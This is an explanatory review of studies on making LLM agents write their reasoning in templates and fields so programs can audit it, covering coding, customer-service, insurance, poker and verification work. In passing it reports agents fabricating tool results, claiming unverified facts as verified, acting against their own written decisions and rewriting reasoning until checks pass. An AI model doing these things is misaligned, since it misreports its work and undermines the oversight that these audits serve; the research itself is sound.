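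The closest thing to a control is a small bug-finding test in which the model received all the relevant code and could not explore. The template raised its score from 55.6% to 63.9%, and reading more files can't explain that. But the percentages correspond to 36 bugs, so the gain is only three bugs. The template may also have made the model write more, so extra effort could still explain the gain.

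One Java bug shows how a template can help with little extra searching. A program crashed because a function kept calling itself. The free-form agent blamed that function after one turn. With the template, the agent took two turns and traced how the program had reached the crash. It found that an earlier function had overwritten a safe setting with one that referred to itself. The developers had fixed the bug in that earlier function.

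### A rerun by other researchers

Researchers at the University of California, Davis, and Amazon tested the certificate again in *Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Their agents had to predict whether a single patch would pass its tests, without a known fix to compare it with. The free-form agent and the agent with the certificate had the same tools and the same 60-turn limit.

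The certificate made little difference. On 128 patches from SWE-bench-Live, Opus 4.8 scored 69.5% in free form and 68.8% with the certificate. On 200 patches from DeepSWE, a harder set, it scored 65.5% and 69.0%. Two other models, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5, shifted by about three points or less, more often down than up on SWE-bench-Live and slightly up on DeepSWE. A fourth, Qwen3-Next-80B, rarely reached a correct verdict under either condition. The study by He and colleagues ran each condition only once, so small differences could be noise, and it tested the certificate as a competitor to their own system. Even so, the gains that Ugare and Chandra found did not appear in this related task with newer models.

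The rival system also uses a template, but software manages it. The software stores each completed field, shows the agent which fields still lack evidence, and blocks a verdict until the agent has met the requirements. On SWE-bench-Live, the system raised GLM-5's accuracy from 54.7% to 63.0%. He and colleagues then limited their system to the number of turns the plain agent had used, and its score did not change, so extra turns don't explain its advantage. The original study lacks this kind of control, although the result applies to the managed system and not to the certificate in a prompt.

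Another comparison suggests why the managed system did better. He and colleagues measured how high GLM-5 ranked the true location of a bug, using the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct prediction. A perfect score is 1, and always placing the correct location second gives 0.5. On Defects4J, the plain agent scored 0.323 and the agent with the certificate scored 0.240. The score rose to 0.600 when the researchers put the identical certificate into a version of their system that stored the fields and reported progress. For this task, keeping the evidence available to the agent and reminding it of what was missing seem to have mattered far more than the template's wording.

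*Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) separates length from content in another way, by training a model on structured reasoning. In the training examples, a summary of the outcome followed each attempt at a problem. The control replaced each summary with meaningless filler of the same length. Compared with training on unstructured reasoning, the real summaries improved average performance by 3.66% and the filler by 1.69%, so nearly half the gain appeared without the summaries' content. A template used in a prompt, rather than in training, may have different effects.

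### Customer service

The evidence an agent needs is sometimes already in its prompt, buried in a long conversation. *Attentive Reasoning Queries* (Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz, 2025) presents a template for this situation, designed at Emcie, the company that develops Parlant, a framework for customer-service agents. Businesses give these agents guidelines of the form "when this happens, do that". One guideline might be to offer a two-for-one deal when a customer orders a pizza, and another never to recommend pineapple. The agent should make the offer once but avoid recommending pineapple for the whole order.

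For each guideline, the model fills in a template, stating whether the condition holds and why, whether the agent has already taken the action, and whether anything has changed that calls for taking it again. The model must also copy out the guideline before deciding. Karov and colleagues reason that models pay more attention to recent text, so repeating an instruction just before the decision makes the model more likely to follow it.

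The evaluation of the template used 87 scenarios from Parlant's own test suite, each run five times with GPT-4o. The agent succeeded in 90.2% of runs with the template, 86.1% with free-form chain of thought and 81.5% with no written reasoning. A language model judged most of the responses against criteria set in advance.

Longer reasoning can't explain the template's advantage in deciding which guidelines apply. For that task, the model wrote an average of 289 tokens with the template and 405 with free chain of thought. The template still scored higher on the 22 scenarios that tested this task alone, 84.2% against 80.9%. In the other two parts of the system, the model wrote much more with the template, with 596 tokens against 330 for composing messages and 550 against 180 for choosing tools.

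However, the comparison was not quite even. Only the template's prompt had worked examples that showed completed reasoning. The chain-of-thought examples showed just the correct response, so the template's advantage may partly come from better examples. Karov and colleagues also call for tests on scenarios that were not used to develop the template.

### Insurance appeals

*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) applies a longer sequence of steps to prior-authorization appeals, in which a patient contests a health insurer's refusal to approve a treatment in advance. The agent retrieves documents, classifies the case, investigates it, checks the rules, reaches a decision and then challenges that decision before it takes effect. It can overturn the refusal, uphold it, overturn part of it, or send it back because the insurer's notice was defective.

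Seck, an independent researcher, built both the framework and the test set. Seck chose the 11 test cases from a larger set of 26 to expose the failures the framework is meant to prevent. Seck reports 10 correct decisions for the framework and 6 and 5 for two simpler prompts, but the marks in the paper's case-by-case table add up to 9, 5 and 4.

The framework did better either way, but this can't be attributed to its structure. It took at least 13 steps per case, while the simpler prompts used one or two model calls. One of those prompts is called ReAct, but it is a single call with all the documents supplied, so the model takes no actions.

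In one failure, a patient had tried only one drug, and not for long enough to meet the insurer's requirement, so the agent should have upheld the refusal. The agent was using Plan-and-Solve, the second of the simpler prompts, which has the model write a plan and then carry it out. The model wrote about 19,000 characters of analysis and correctly identified that the patient did not meet the requirement, but overturned the refusal anyway. It made this invalid step even though it had written down the evidence against it.

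The framework also held seven of the 11 cases for human review, including both of the cases it got wrong. A random choice of seven cases would have included both errors 38% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the framework can detect its own errors.

### Finding evidence and using it

In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) compared how well agents without templates find evidence with how well they use it. They simulated organisms with 20 invented genes, gave each organism one hidden fault, and let seven models run experiments before naming the fault. Because they had built the simulation, they could calculate which experiments would distinguish the true fault from other plausible ones.

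Where such experiments existed, the agents ran at least one before answering in 91% of sessions, but they named the correct fault in only 30% of those sessions. Within each model, the number of experiments had almost no correlation with correct diagnosis (*r* = −0.05), so a template that only prolonged the search would probably not have helped them.

Gogleva and colleagues then showed the models complete records of earlier investigations. When the record came with two candidate faults and the result to expect from each fault in every experiment, the models chose the correct fault in 88% to 100% of cases. Accuracy fell to between 51% and 74% when the models had to work out the expected results themselves. They could find the decisive result in a long record, but they struggled to work out what each fault implied.

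This suggests that a template should require predictions as well as evidence. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) describes a troubleshooting agent that works roughly this way. The agent names an observation that would weaken its leading explanation, then asks the user about it. For instance, if a water pump sometimes fails to start, the agent may ask whether the motor hums, because a hum would count against the theory that the motor has no power. To add a new explanation partway through, the agent must quote the user's answer that supports it.

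A prediction field might not fix the problem that Gogleva and colleagues found. They supplied correct predictions, but a model filling in the field would have to write its own, which the models struggled to do. The field would at least give a reviewer a specific prediction to check, even if it didn't improve the agent's diagnosis.

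## Automatic checks that read only the written steps

A short program can find some of an agent's mistakes without knowing the right answer, provided the agent has put each fact and conclusion in its own field. Suppose the refund template has fields for the purchase date, the date of the request, the limit in days, the days elapsed, eligibility and the decision. The program can then check every case in four ways:

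1. It counts the days between the two dates and compares the total with the number the agent wrote.
2. It compares that number with the limit and checks that the eligibility field agrees.
3. It checks that the decision is "Refund" for an eligible request and "Refuse" for any other.
4. It looks in the log of tool calls to see whether the agent paid, and compares this with the decision.

The program needs the shop's rule, but nobody has to work out beforehand which customers deserve a refund. Of the four faulty kettle runs, it catches the invalid step, because 39 days exceeds the 30-day limit, and the action mismatch, because the agent wrote "Refuse" and then paid. It misses the false entry, because 12 March and 10 April are 29 days apart and all the fields agree. The run with an unrecorded cause also fails the checks, because the rule makes no exception for goodwill, but the program does not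 show that the customer's anger mattered.

How many errors these checks catch in practice depends on which kinds a model tends to make. Most of the evidence comes from models answering single questions, and some comes from agents playing poker with a template very similar to the refund template. One study covers customer-service agents that had tools but no template.

### Reasoning written like a program's log

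When programmers look for a fault, they often have the program print a log of each function it calls, what went in and what came out. Cohen and Cohen (2024), in *Watch Your Steps*, had language models write their reasoning in the same form. In this format, the kettle case might read:

```
Calling days_between('2 March', '10 April')...
...days_between returned 39
Calling within_limit(39, 30)...
...within_limit returned False
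Calling decide(False)...
...decide returned 'Refuse'
```

The model writes every line, including the outputs, without running a program. Its prompt describes each step and gives a few worked traces. Many of the steps could not be written as ordinary code. One of Cohen and Cohen's tasks is to judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and it includes a step that names the sport a person or phrase belongs to. That step requires knowing, for example, that Santi Cazorla plays soccer.

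Cohen and Cohen tested the format with a 2024 Claude Sonnet model on the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems for language models. The model invented no step names, and 99.3% of its calls were well formed, so software could split nearly every trace into steps. Its average accuracy was 86.4% with the format and 85.5% with ordinary chain of thought. But on a subset of six tasks, all five open-weight models did worse with the format, by 3 to 13 points.

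A well-formed trace can still be wrong, and Cohen and Cohen read a sample of the failures to locate the errors. In 77.8% of these failures, a step returned a wrong output, for example that Cazorla plays rugby. In the other 22.2%, no single output was clearly wrong, but the model chose the wrong sequence of steps or passed the wrong value between them. In one illustration, the model correctly writes that Cazorla plays soccer but then passes "rugby" to the step that compares the two sports.

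A program could catch that copying mistake by comparing two pieces of text, but not the claim that Cazorla plays rugby, because nothing else in the trace contradicts it. For some steps, such as counting days, the program can redo the work and compare results. But where a step depends on knowledge or on reading a document, a check on the written steps can only establish that the model used the step's output consistently. Most of the errors on these tasks were in steps of this kind, which are harder to check.

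### One step for every rule

In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng and colleagues trained models to write traces in this Python-like format by default, then wrote small programs to audit the traces. Each audit tests for one flaw that a person anticipated.

Some of the tasks involve medical scores that doctors calculate by adding points. One common score for stroke risk, for instance, gives one point for high blood pressure and two for an age of 75 or over. A natural audit for such a task, which needs no information about the patient, is to require one evaluation step for each rule. If a score has seven rules and the model evaluates only six, the trace fails regardless of the total.

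How useful such an audit is depends on how many traces it flags and how often those are wrong. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 14% of traces fail the audit, and that 21% of the failing traces have the right answer, compared with 47% of the traces that pass. Out of 1,000 traces, the numbers would be:

| | Wrong answer | Right answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the audit | 111 | 29 | 140 |
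| Passed the audit | 456 | 404 | 860 |
| Total | 567 | 433 | 1,000 |

At these assumed rates, 79% of flagged traces would have a wrong answer, compared with 57% of all traces. The audit would therefore be a reasonable way to choose which traces to read first, but a poor way to decide which answers to trust. It would catch only 111 of the 567 wrong answers, or about 20%, while flagging the same share of traces (14%) at random would catch 14%. Passing the audit would lower the chance of a wrong answer only from 57% to 53%.

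No audit that flags only 140 answers could catch many more of these errors, because even if all 140 were wrong, they would account for just under a quarter of the errors. The other errors would not change the number of steps. For example, a model can evaluate every rule of the score and still misread the patient's age.

The 79% is also high largely because the imagined model is often wrong. An audit that is precise on a hard benchmark may produce mostly false alarms on an agent that is usually right. In the table, the audit flags 20% of wrong answers and 7% of right ones. Suppose a shop used an audit with those rates on an agent that made a mistake in 5% of refunds. Out of 1,000 refunds, the audit would flag about 10 of the 50 mistakes and about 64 of the 950 correct decisions, so only one flag in seven or eight would be a real mistake.

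Figures like these also wouldn't establish that skipping a rule caused the wrong answers. Scores with many rules give a model more chances to skip one and more chances to go wrong elsewhere, so some of the gap could reflect harder cases. This doesn't matter to a reviewer choosing which traces to read, but a developer who forces the model to write the missing step might fix fewer answers than the gap suggests.

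An audit can also find real flaws that don't affect the answer. If a task uses a formula instead of points, and the grader accepts any answer within a margin of the correct value, small arithmetic errors don't make an answer wrong. For example, the body mass index of someone who weighs 70 kg and is 1.75 m tall is 70 divided by 1.75². If a model rounds 1.75² from 3.0625 to 3.06, the index still comes to 22.9.

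Whether an inconsistency in the written steps matters depends on the task. A refund deadline leaves no margin for error, so miscounting by one day can make a valid request look late. Whoever writes an audit therefore has to decide which inconsistencies are worth a reviewer's time. They can test that decision only on cases with known answers, even though the audit itself runs without them.

### Unusual sequences of steps

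Writing audits by hand requires someone who understands the task well enough to predict how a model will fail at it. Leng and colleagues' other method, the typicality audit, removes this requirement. It learns which patterns of steps are normal from a collection of traces, then flags traces that depart from them.

The audit uses what Cohen and Cohen call an abstract trace, which keeps the step names and drops their inputs and outputs. For the kettle, it would be `days_between`, `within_limit`, `decide`. A simple typicality model could record how often each step follows the one before it and multiply these frequencies to get a probability for the whole sequence. If `decide` comes straight after `days_between` in only 2% of traces, a trace with that jump gets a low probability, and the audit flags it. This flag would be useful because the agent has decided without comparing the days with the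 limit.

But this method can't detect errors inside a step. The trace in which Cazorla plays rugby has the same step names as the correct trace, and so does the one in which the model copied the wrong sport. The method can detect skipped, repeated and misplaced steps, but such errors made up at most 22.2% of Cohen and Cohen's sample, the share in which no output was clearly wrong.

How much a typicality audit can learn also depends on how varied the normal sequences are. Cohen and Cohen measured how varied each task's abstract traces were by their entropy, −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of traces that follow sequence *i*. The entropy is zero when every trace follows the same sequence. Tasks with higher entropy tended to have more errors of sequence or copying (correlation 0.51), while the number of steps in a trace was almost unrelated to these errors (0.04).

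This comparison between tasks suggests where a developer should expect trouble, but not which trace is wrong. The two tasks with the most varied sequences, sorting words and evaluating logical expressions, had no errors of this kind in the sample. Each task's inputs vary in size and structure, so a model that works through them correctly will write different steps each time. A typicality audit could easily flag that variation as misbehavior.

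Leng and colleagues report that typicality audits can flag probable errors. However, when they prompted Claude Sonnet 3.5 to write traces in the format and applied the audit to the rule-based medical scores, typical traces were no more accurate than unusual ones. Before using this kind of audit, developers should check on cases with known answers that unusual traces from their model and task are less accurate.

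Some tools for monitoring agents look for loops and other unusual patterns in a run, such as repeated calls to the same tool. But according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), an omission barely changes a run's structure, because what remains looks like ordinary text and tool use. If an agent forgets to check a customer's identity, for example, the conversation is slightly shorter but otherwise normal. A template makes some omissions easier to detect, since a program can check whether an identity field is empty or missing, but this only works for omissions the template's designer anticipated.

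### Four lines at a poker table

The studies so far test whether a trace has the right steps. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested whether each step follows from the ones before, using a template short enough for a program to check completely. Language-model agents played Texas Hold'em poker against one another in a simulator, and before each action they had to fill in four labeled lines:

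- EQUITY is the agent's estimate of its chance of winning the hand.
- POT_ODDS is the price of staying in, that is, the chips needed to call divided by the pot including that call.
- RULE is the rule for choosing an action.
- DECISION is fold, check, call or raise.

The agent only had to copy out the rule given in the prompt, which was to fold if its equity was below the pot odds, raise if its equity exceeded them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. After the four lines, the agent wrote the action in JSON for the simulator to carry out.

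In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its equity as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167. The pot odds would be 0.167 if, for example, the agent had to pay 10 chips to stay in and the pot already held 50, since 10 / (50 + 10) ≈ 0.167. The threshold for raising is 0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217. Haiku's equity of 0.42 is well above that, so the rule requires a raise, but Haiku wrote "call".

The written explanation was that calling was profitable and that the hand was too marginal, against several opponents, to justify raising. The first claim is true because, ignoring later bets, a player with a 42% chance of winning a 60-chip pot gets back 25 chips on average for the 10 paid. But under the rule, a profitable call isn't enough reason to call if the equity is high enough to raise. The step is therefore invalid, and a program can detect this with one addition and one comparison, without knowing the cards.

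To see how common such errors were, Wang compared each decision with a reference action. The simulator estimated the true equity by playing out 500 random deals, then applied much the same thresholds as the written rule. Haiku made 1,928 decisions with a fully readable response and matched the reference in 62.1% of them. Of the 731 that didn't match, 653 had all four lines in readable form, and Wang sorted these into three groups. The same test on DeepSeek-Reasoner, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave a very different mix:

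| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with all four lines readable | 653 | 466 |
| Bad input: stated equity off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Rule misapplied | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline: close to a threshold | 28.8% | 40.1% |
| Misapplications as a share of all readable decisions | 11.3% | 3.1% |

Misapplied rules are the errors visible from the four lines alone. They account for a third of Haiku's errors but only a twelfth of DeepSeek's, so the same checking program would be far more useful for Haiku than for DeepSeek. DeepSeek applied the rule well, but to poor estimates of its equity. About four-fifths of the larger errors in these estimates were underestimates, and a reader without the simulation would have no reason to doubt them. Better logic in the checker wouldn't help find these false entries.

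DeepSeek's figures are somewhat less certain than Haiku's because only 62% of its responses were readable, compared with 95% of Haiku's. DeepSeek sometimes ended its turn before writing the labeled lines. Wang argues that the missing responses are unlikely to close a gap as large as the one between 8% and 33%.

Wang also describes the breakdown as independent of the reference because it compares the agent's decision with the agent's own lines. That is true of checking whether a decision follows from the rule, but the breakdown as a whole depends on the reference, because the simulation determined which decisions counted as errors and which inputs counted as bad. The 11.3% in the table equals 218 misapplications out of 1,928 decisions, so it seems to leave out cases in which Haiku broke the rule but happened to match the reference. A program that read only the lines would flag those cases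 too.

### A preference for caution

In 99.5% of Haiku's 218 misapplications, the rule required a raise and Haiku called, checked or folded instead. Its stated equity was on average 0.19 above the threshold for raising, and more than 0.10 above in 72% of cases. Wang infers that Haiku can compare the numbers but that phrases like "marginal strength" override the result, since a model that was bad at comparing numbers would err in both directions.

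This inference needs some care, because an agent that should raise can only err by being too passive. If the rule usually required a raise, most errors would be passive even if Haiku had no preference for caution. The rule does require many raises. When nobody has bet, a player can stay in for free, so the pot odds are zero and the rule requires a raise with any equity above 0.05. The size of the margins is better evidence for Wang's reading than the 99.5%, since a model that confused numbers at random would presumably do so most often when they were close.

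Wang chose a simplified rule as a fixed standard and doesn't present it as ideal poker. A good player would often decline to raise with a weak hand against several opponents, so some of Haiku's departures from its instructions may have been sensible. The checker can establish that a decision breaks the written rule, but someone has to judge whether the rule was a good one. In the refund case, the shop would presumably want its rule followed even when the agent reasons that an exception would build goodwill.

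To test whether the hedging could be reduced, Wang added an instruction to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats about the quality of the hand. In a separate run of 150 hands, with two seats using each version of the prompt, the share of decisions that misapplied the rule fell from 13.9% to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Of the remaining misapplications, 96.4% were still on the cautious side.

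So Haiku could follow the rule more often than it had been. The new instruction also required the agent to raise above the threshold "even with a weak-looking hand", which directly addressed its error. A more general request to follow the rule might have worked less well. Still, this example shows how named lines can help a developer. They revealed a frequent error, along with its direction and size, and the developer could then write an instruction to correct it.

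The four-line template seems to have made errors easier to find, but not much rarer. In Wang's main experiment, Haiku matched the reference in 61.0% of decisions with ordinary chain of thought, 53.1% when it gave only an action, and 54.6% when it gave only an action but had the rule in its prompt. With the four lines it matched in 62.1%, close to the figure for ordinary chain of thought, though this result comes from a separate run.

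### Reading the decision from a tag

To detect an action mismatch, a program needs the agent's decision. Without a decision field, it has to infer the decision from free text, and Wang measured how inaccurate this can be.

The free-text method searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last match as the agent's decision. By this measure, Haiku's action contradicted its stated decision 26.4% of the time. When Wang used the explicit DECISION line instead, the rate was 0.7%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, the rate fell from 22.0% to 1.8%.

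The high figures came from the reading method, not the agents. A player who reasons well mentions several options, and the last one mentioned is often not the one chosen. The phrase search also found no decision in about half of Haiku's responses, while the tag was readable in 95% of them. An auditor who relied on the phrase search would have wrongly concluded that Haiku ignored its own reasoning in a quarter of its decisions.

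DeepSeek-Reasoner keeps its reasoning in a separate field, so its answers contained almost no free text to search. Its mismatch rate, measured from the tag, was 1.4% among the 62% of responses that included a tag.

The comparison shows that an error in the checker can be many times larger than the error it is meant to measure, and that adding one line to the template removes most of this problem. It doesn't show that free text is unreadable, since a more careful method of reading it, such as a judge, would surely do better than a search for the last matching phrase.

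The 0.7% shouldn't be taken as a general rate of action mismatch for agents. In Wang's setup, the agent writes "DECISION: call" and then, almost immediately, writes "call" again in JSON, so the two have little chance to differ. An agent that needs ten tool calls to carry out its written decision has many more chances to depart from it, and the evidence from poker doesn't cover that case.

### Prose without fields

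A developer may want to check reasoning that has no fields, for instance because the template lowers a model's accuracy. The developer can let the model reason in free text and have another model translate the result into a form that software can check.

*VeryTrace* (2026) describes a system of this kind. After the translation, a program checks the arithmetic and whether each step uses only results from earlier steps. A judge examines what the program can't, such as assumptions based on common sense, looking at one step at a time with the relevant facts. If a check fails, the system reports where, and the original model tries to repair its reasoning.

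*VeriCoT* (Feng et al., 2026) translates each step into formal logic and checks it with a logic solver, a program that determines whether a statement follows from a set of premises. It keeps the premises in ordinary language so that a person can see what the step depends on and object to a premise that has no basis. Feng et al. tested it on logic, legal and biomedical questions and report that passing the check strongly predicts a correct final answer.

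In both systems, the software checks the translation rather than the original. A translator that misreads "unless" or adds a premise the model never stated may hide an invalid step or create one. The same risk arises when a model reasons freely and then rewrites the result into a template. Wang's phrase search is a crude example of this problem, and a good translator should make far fewer mistakes.

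The repair loop in *VeryTrace* also affects what an auditor sees. If a model rewrites its reasoning until the check passes, the final version will be consistent whether the model corrected a real error or adjusted the steps to fit a conclusion it already had. The trace should keep the rejected versions, which would help an auditor tell these cases apart.

### Rules taken from an agent's instructions

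Agents usually work under written instructions that contain rules software can check a run against, even if the agent filled in no template. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) introduces AgentPex, a tool that does this automatically. It first converts each trace to a standard format. A language model then turns the agent's instructions and tool descriptions into a list of rules. Finally, judges compare each trace with the rules and give it a score out of 100.

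They applied it to 424 traces from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and phone companies. The benchmark's own scoring mainly tests whether the database ends up in the correct state and whether the agent told the customer the right things.

In one of the airline tasks, a customer suspects that some of her seven bookings are duplicates. The agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found the conflicts and canceled the two bookings she chose. The benchmark gave it full marks. AgentPex gave it 85, because the agent had several times written to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions prohibited, and had remarked that her itinerary now made more sense, which counted as a subjective comment. The agent had also not looked up the bookings again to confirm the cancellations. That step came from a plan AgentPex had generated for the task, so skipping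 it was a departure from the checker's plan more than from a rule the agent had been given.

Among 58 Claude runs with a perfect result, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation of procedure. This is less alarming than it sounds, because most of the violations that the tool found in Claude's runs (449 of 723) were messages that combined text with a tool call. In another 11, the agent added numbers without using a calculator as required. In the example that Sharma and colleagues give, the agent still correctly added $248 and $259 to get $507.

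The tool was worse at finding runs that had actually failed. Sharma and colleagues tested how well the score for one group of rules, those about how the agent should respond, separated failed runs from successful ones. In a random pair of one failed and one successful run, the failed run had the lower score 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A cutoff of 65 points flagged 48% of the failed runs. This benchmark may be hard for language models to judge in general. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* cites another study in which no combination of five judges and five prompts scored above 65% on the same measure when looking for runs that falsely appeared successful.

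People checked 13 of the reported violations against the full traces and found that all 13 were real, so mistaken flags don't seem to explain the weak result. But breaking a rule about style has little to do with whether the agent cancels the right booking, and some failures, especially errors in the database, can't be reliably seen in the conversation.

Many of the rules don't need a judge. A program can check whether a message contains both text and a tool call, and will get the same answer every time. Sharma and colleagues recommend separating rules of this kind from those that need judgment, such as whether a comment is subjective. A template would let a program check more of the rules. If the agent had to record how it verified a customer's identity before changing an account, a program could at least find the runs in which that field was empty.

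Checking a trace with AgentPex took nine model calls and a little over two minutes, and cost about two cents, so a company could afford to check every run. Using the results is harder. Sharma and colleagues warn that developers will stop reading the flags if they receive one for every minor lapse. Average scores are not much help either, since the three models tested all averaged between 58 and 63 but differed in the kinds of violation they committed. Claude had by far the most messages that combined text with a tool call, while OpenAI's o4-mini was the only model that skipped a required identity check, which it did seven times.

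## Checking the written steps against the environment

In the kettle example, the agent misreads 2 March as 12 March. Checks that read only the written fields miss this error because the fields are consistent with each other. To find it, a reviewer or a program has to check the date against the order record.

Errors of this kind seem to be common in runs that fail. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to their earliest error. In 25 runs (26%), an agent had fabricated something, such as the result of a lookup it never performed. In another ten, an agent had misread or dropped something it was shown. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the run failed, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In a task involving gyms, one agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still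 reported the gyms as verified. A language model classified the errors, and the study reports no human check of its categories, so the percentages are rough.

### Claims a program can look up

A program can compare an entry with its source only if the entry names the source. "Purchased 12 March" does not, but the agent could write:

> Claim: The purchase date is 12 March.
>
> Source: Order record 5518, field "purchase_date".
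>
> Type: Exact value.

The program opens record 5518, finds the date 2 March and rejects the entry. It has to read the original record or the tool's logged output, because the agent's copy may contain the same mistake as the entry.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) uses this three-part form to review personal-assistant agents after a run. Its system, Sauron, has a language model investigate the run and write the claims, so the claims come from the reviewer rather than the agent, but the check works the same way. Software fetches the cited content and compares exact values. If a claim needs interpretation, a separate model call checks it, given only the claim and the cited passage. Sauron rejects any claim whose source it can't retrieve.

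Sanayei and colleagues planted faults in 637 runs and paired each with a clean version. Sauron flagged 97% of the faulty runs and 2% of the clean ones. It caught every silent write failure, in which an agent's action has no effect on the environment, without a false alarm. On the same failures, two other judges that had the full trace flagged the clean versions more often than the faulty ones. The equivalent for the shop would be a refund call that appears in the trace although no money moved, a failure visible only in the accounts.

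A simpler test checks whether each value appears anywhere in the tool outputs. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, applied it to every name, path and number in agents' answers about Python code. With the default prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered 49.7% of the questions correctly, but none of those correct answers passed the test. Elkoussy and Perez think larger models often answered from memory instead of reading the files. The test also passes any refusal that contains no names or numbers, and it ignores what a value refers to. If the shop delivered the kettle on 12 March, the order record would contain that date, and the false purchase date would pass.

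### From an explanation to formal statements

Most agents explain themselves in prose, which a program can't compare with anything directly. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, had a model translate such explanations into formal statements that a logic program could test. They define a correct explanation by two conditions:

1. The code implies the agent's claims.
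2. The agent's claims imply its conclusion.

The second condition makes the record consistent. The first makes it true.

Their simpler task used 20 bugs from Google's internal projects in which a program used a variable before giving it a value. A testing tool had already detected the bugs, and the agent had to explain their causes. The check had five steps:

1. The agent searched the code and wrote an explanation with excerpts.
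2. It retrieved any relevant code that the excerpts had left out.
3. A model call turned the explanation into a line-by-line path of the faulty value.
4. Another call translated this path into facts in Datalog, a logic language, using a fixed vocabulary. One such fact is that a variable is uninitialized at a given line of a given file.
5. Soufflé, a program that runs Datalog, tested whether the facts formed a complete chain.

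Without the file and line numbers, the chain is ∃*x* ∃*y*: uninitialized(*x*) ∧ flow(*x*, *y*) ∧ use(*y*). This means that some variable *x* is uninitialized, its value flows to *y*, and the program uses *y*.

The agent explained each bug five times, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. Soufflé confirmed only 18 of these after one translation. When Sistla and colleagues ran the translation five times and merged the facts, Soufflé confirmed 36, including at least one explanation for 13 of the 20 bugs. The other 52 valid explanations ended as "don't know", mainly because the translating model had left out facts that the explanation contained. With a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Soufflé confirmed 27 after one translation. It confirmed none of the invalid explanations.

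Sistla and colleagues tested only the second condition and left the first to future work. A confirmed explanation therefore contains a complete chain of claims, but no program has checked that the code contains that chain. Merging translations adds to the risk. The researchers expect the formal check to catch any inconsistencies that merging introduces, but the condition above only looks for facts that are present. An extra fact can complete a chain but never break one, so a false fact could help a bad explanation pass, and the kettle run with the wrong date would pass a check like this.

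The second task was to decide whether two pieces of code were equivalent. Here the model translated the code that the agent had retrieved, so the result could contradict the agent's explanation. In one pair, both versions looped through a piece of text, but one read each character before checking that its position was within the text, and the other checked first. The agent called them equivalent because they covered the same positions. But if the starting position is past the end of the text, the version that reads first accesses memory outside it. The translation recorded the different order, and Soufflé reported that the versions were not equivalent.

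The agent was wrong about eight of the 20 pairs, and the check caught six of those errors. It missed the other two because the agent had not retrieved all the relevant code, and the check relied on that incomplete material. Of the 12 correct answers, the check confirmed nine and rejected three. In one of those three, the only difference was that one version used a "switch" statement and the other a series of "if" statements, and the vocabulary couldn't express that these do the same thing. Translation was less of an obstacle here. With a single pass, at least one of three attempts lacked necessary facts for seven pairs, but repeating the step up to five times supplied them.

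Catching six of the eight errors is weak evidence that the check works, because a program that always answered "not equivalent" would have caught the same six. The check treats functions with different names as different, and it reported equivalence for only three of the 20 pairs. All three reports were right, which is more useful evidence, but three is a very small number, and Sistla and colleagues had chosen 15 of the pairs because the vocabulary could describe them.

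### Software that grades the evidence

The managed template that He and colleagues built for coding agents, which outperformed the code certificate in a prompt, takes more of these decisions away from the model. The model proposes entries, and the surrounding software gives each field one of four grades:

- **Open:** the field has no entry.
- **Filled:** it has text but no recognized source.
- **Cited:** it names a file and line that exist.
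- **Witnessed:** the software ran the code and observed the claimed event.

The model can't raise a field's grade by asserting something. If it writes that it reproduced a crash, the field stays at "cited" until the software reproduces the crash itself. The software also refuses to accept a patch if a field records a failing test. It never deletes an entry, so an auditor can recompute the decision later without running the model. He et al. shuffled the entries of sampled runs into 25 different orders and got the same decision every time.

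The "cited" grade is much weaker than it sounds because the software doesn't check whether the cited line supports the claim. The wrong date in "Purchased 12 March, order record, line 4" would earn the same grade as the correct one. Agents couldn't run code when predicting whether patches would pass their tests, so "cited" was the highest grade available. Even a full set of citations evidently does little to guarantee a correct verdict on a hard task. With the system, GLM-5 judged 50.7% of the DeepSWE patches correctly, counting runs that reached no verdict as wrong. Half the patches were good, so guessing would score 50%.

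The rules did help on the easier set, SWE-bench-Live. He and colleagues measured how well GLM-5 identified bad patches with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the model misses bad patches or rejects good ones. GLM-5 scored 0.268 with the certificate in the prompt, 0.301 when software stored the same fields and reported progress, and 0.383 after they redesigned the fields and added the rules for permitting a verdict. Storage alone had brought most of the improvement in locating bugs, so the rules seem to matter more when the agent has to approve or reject something.

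The results are far stronger where the software can rerun the code. In another test, an analyzer flagged a line that might crash, and the agent had to write a small program that made it crash. The software then ran the program and checked where it crashed. Across 142 pairs of faulty and repaired code, the software confirmed a crash in every faulty version and in none of the repaired ones, although the agent submitted attempts for 138 of the repaired versions. On real projects, GLM-5 confirmed 293 of 475 warnings of one kind, compared with 253 for an agent with an ordinary command line.

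A failed attempt to cause a crash doesn't show that the warning was false, since a better program might have caused it. The check can also be fooled, because on its own it would have certified two fake crash reports that He and colleagues wrote, though no agent produced such a fake. In the kettle example, the equivalent of a witnessed entry would be the software fetching the purchase date and counting the days itself, much as an agent can pass its final calculation to a tool.

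### When the checker is a language model

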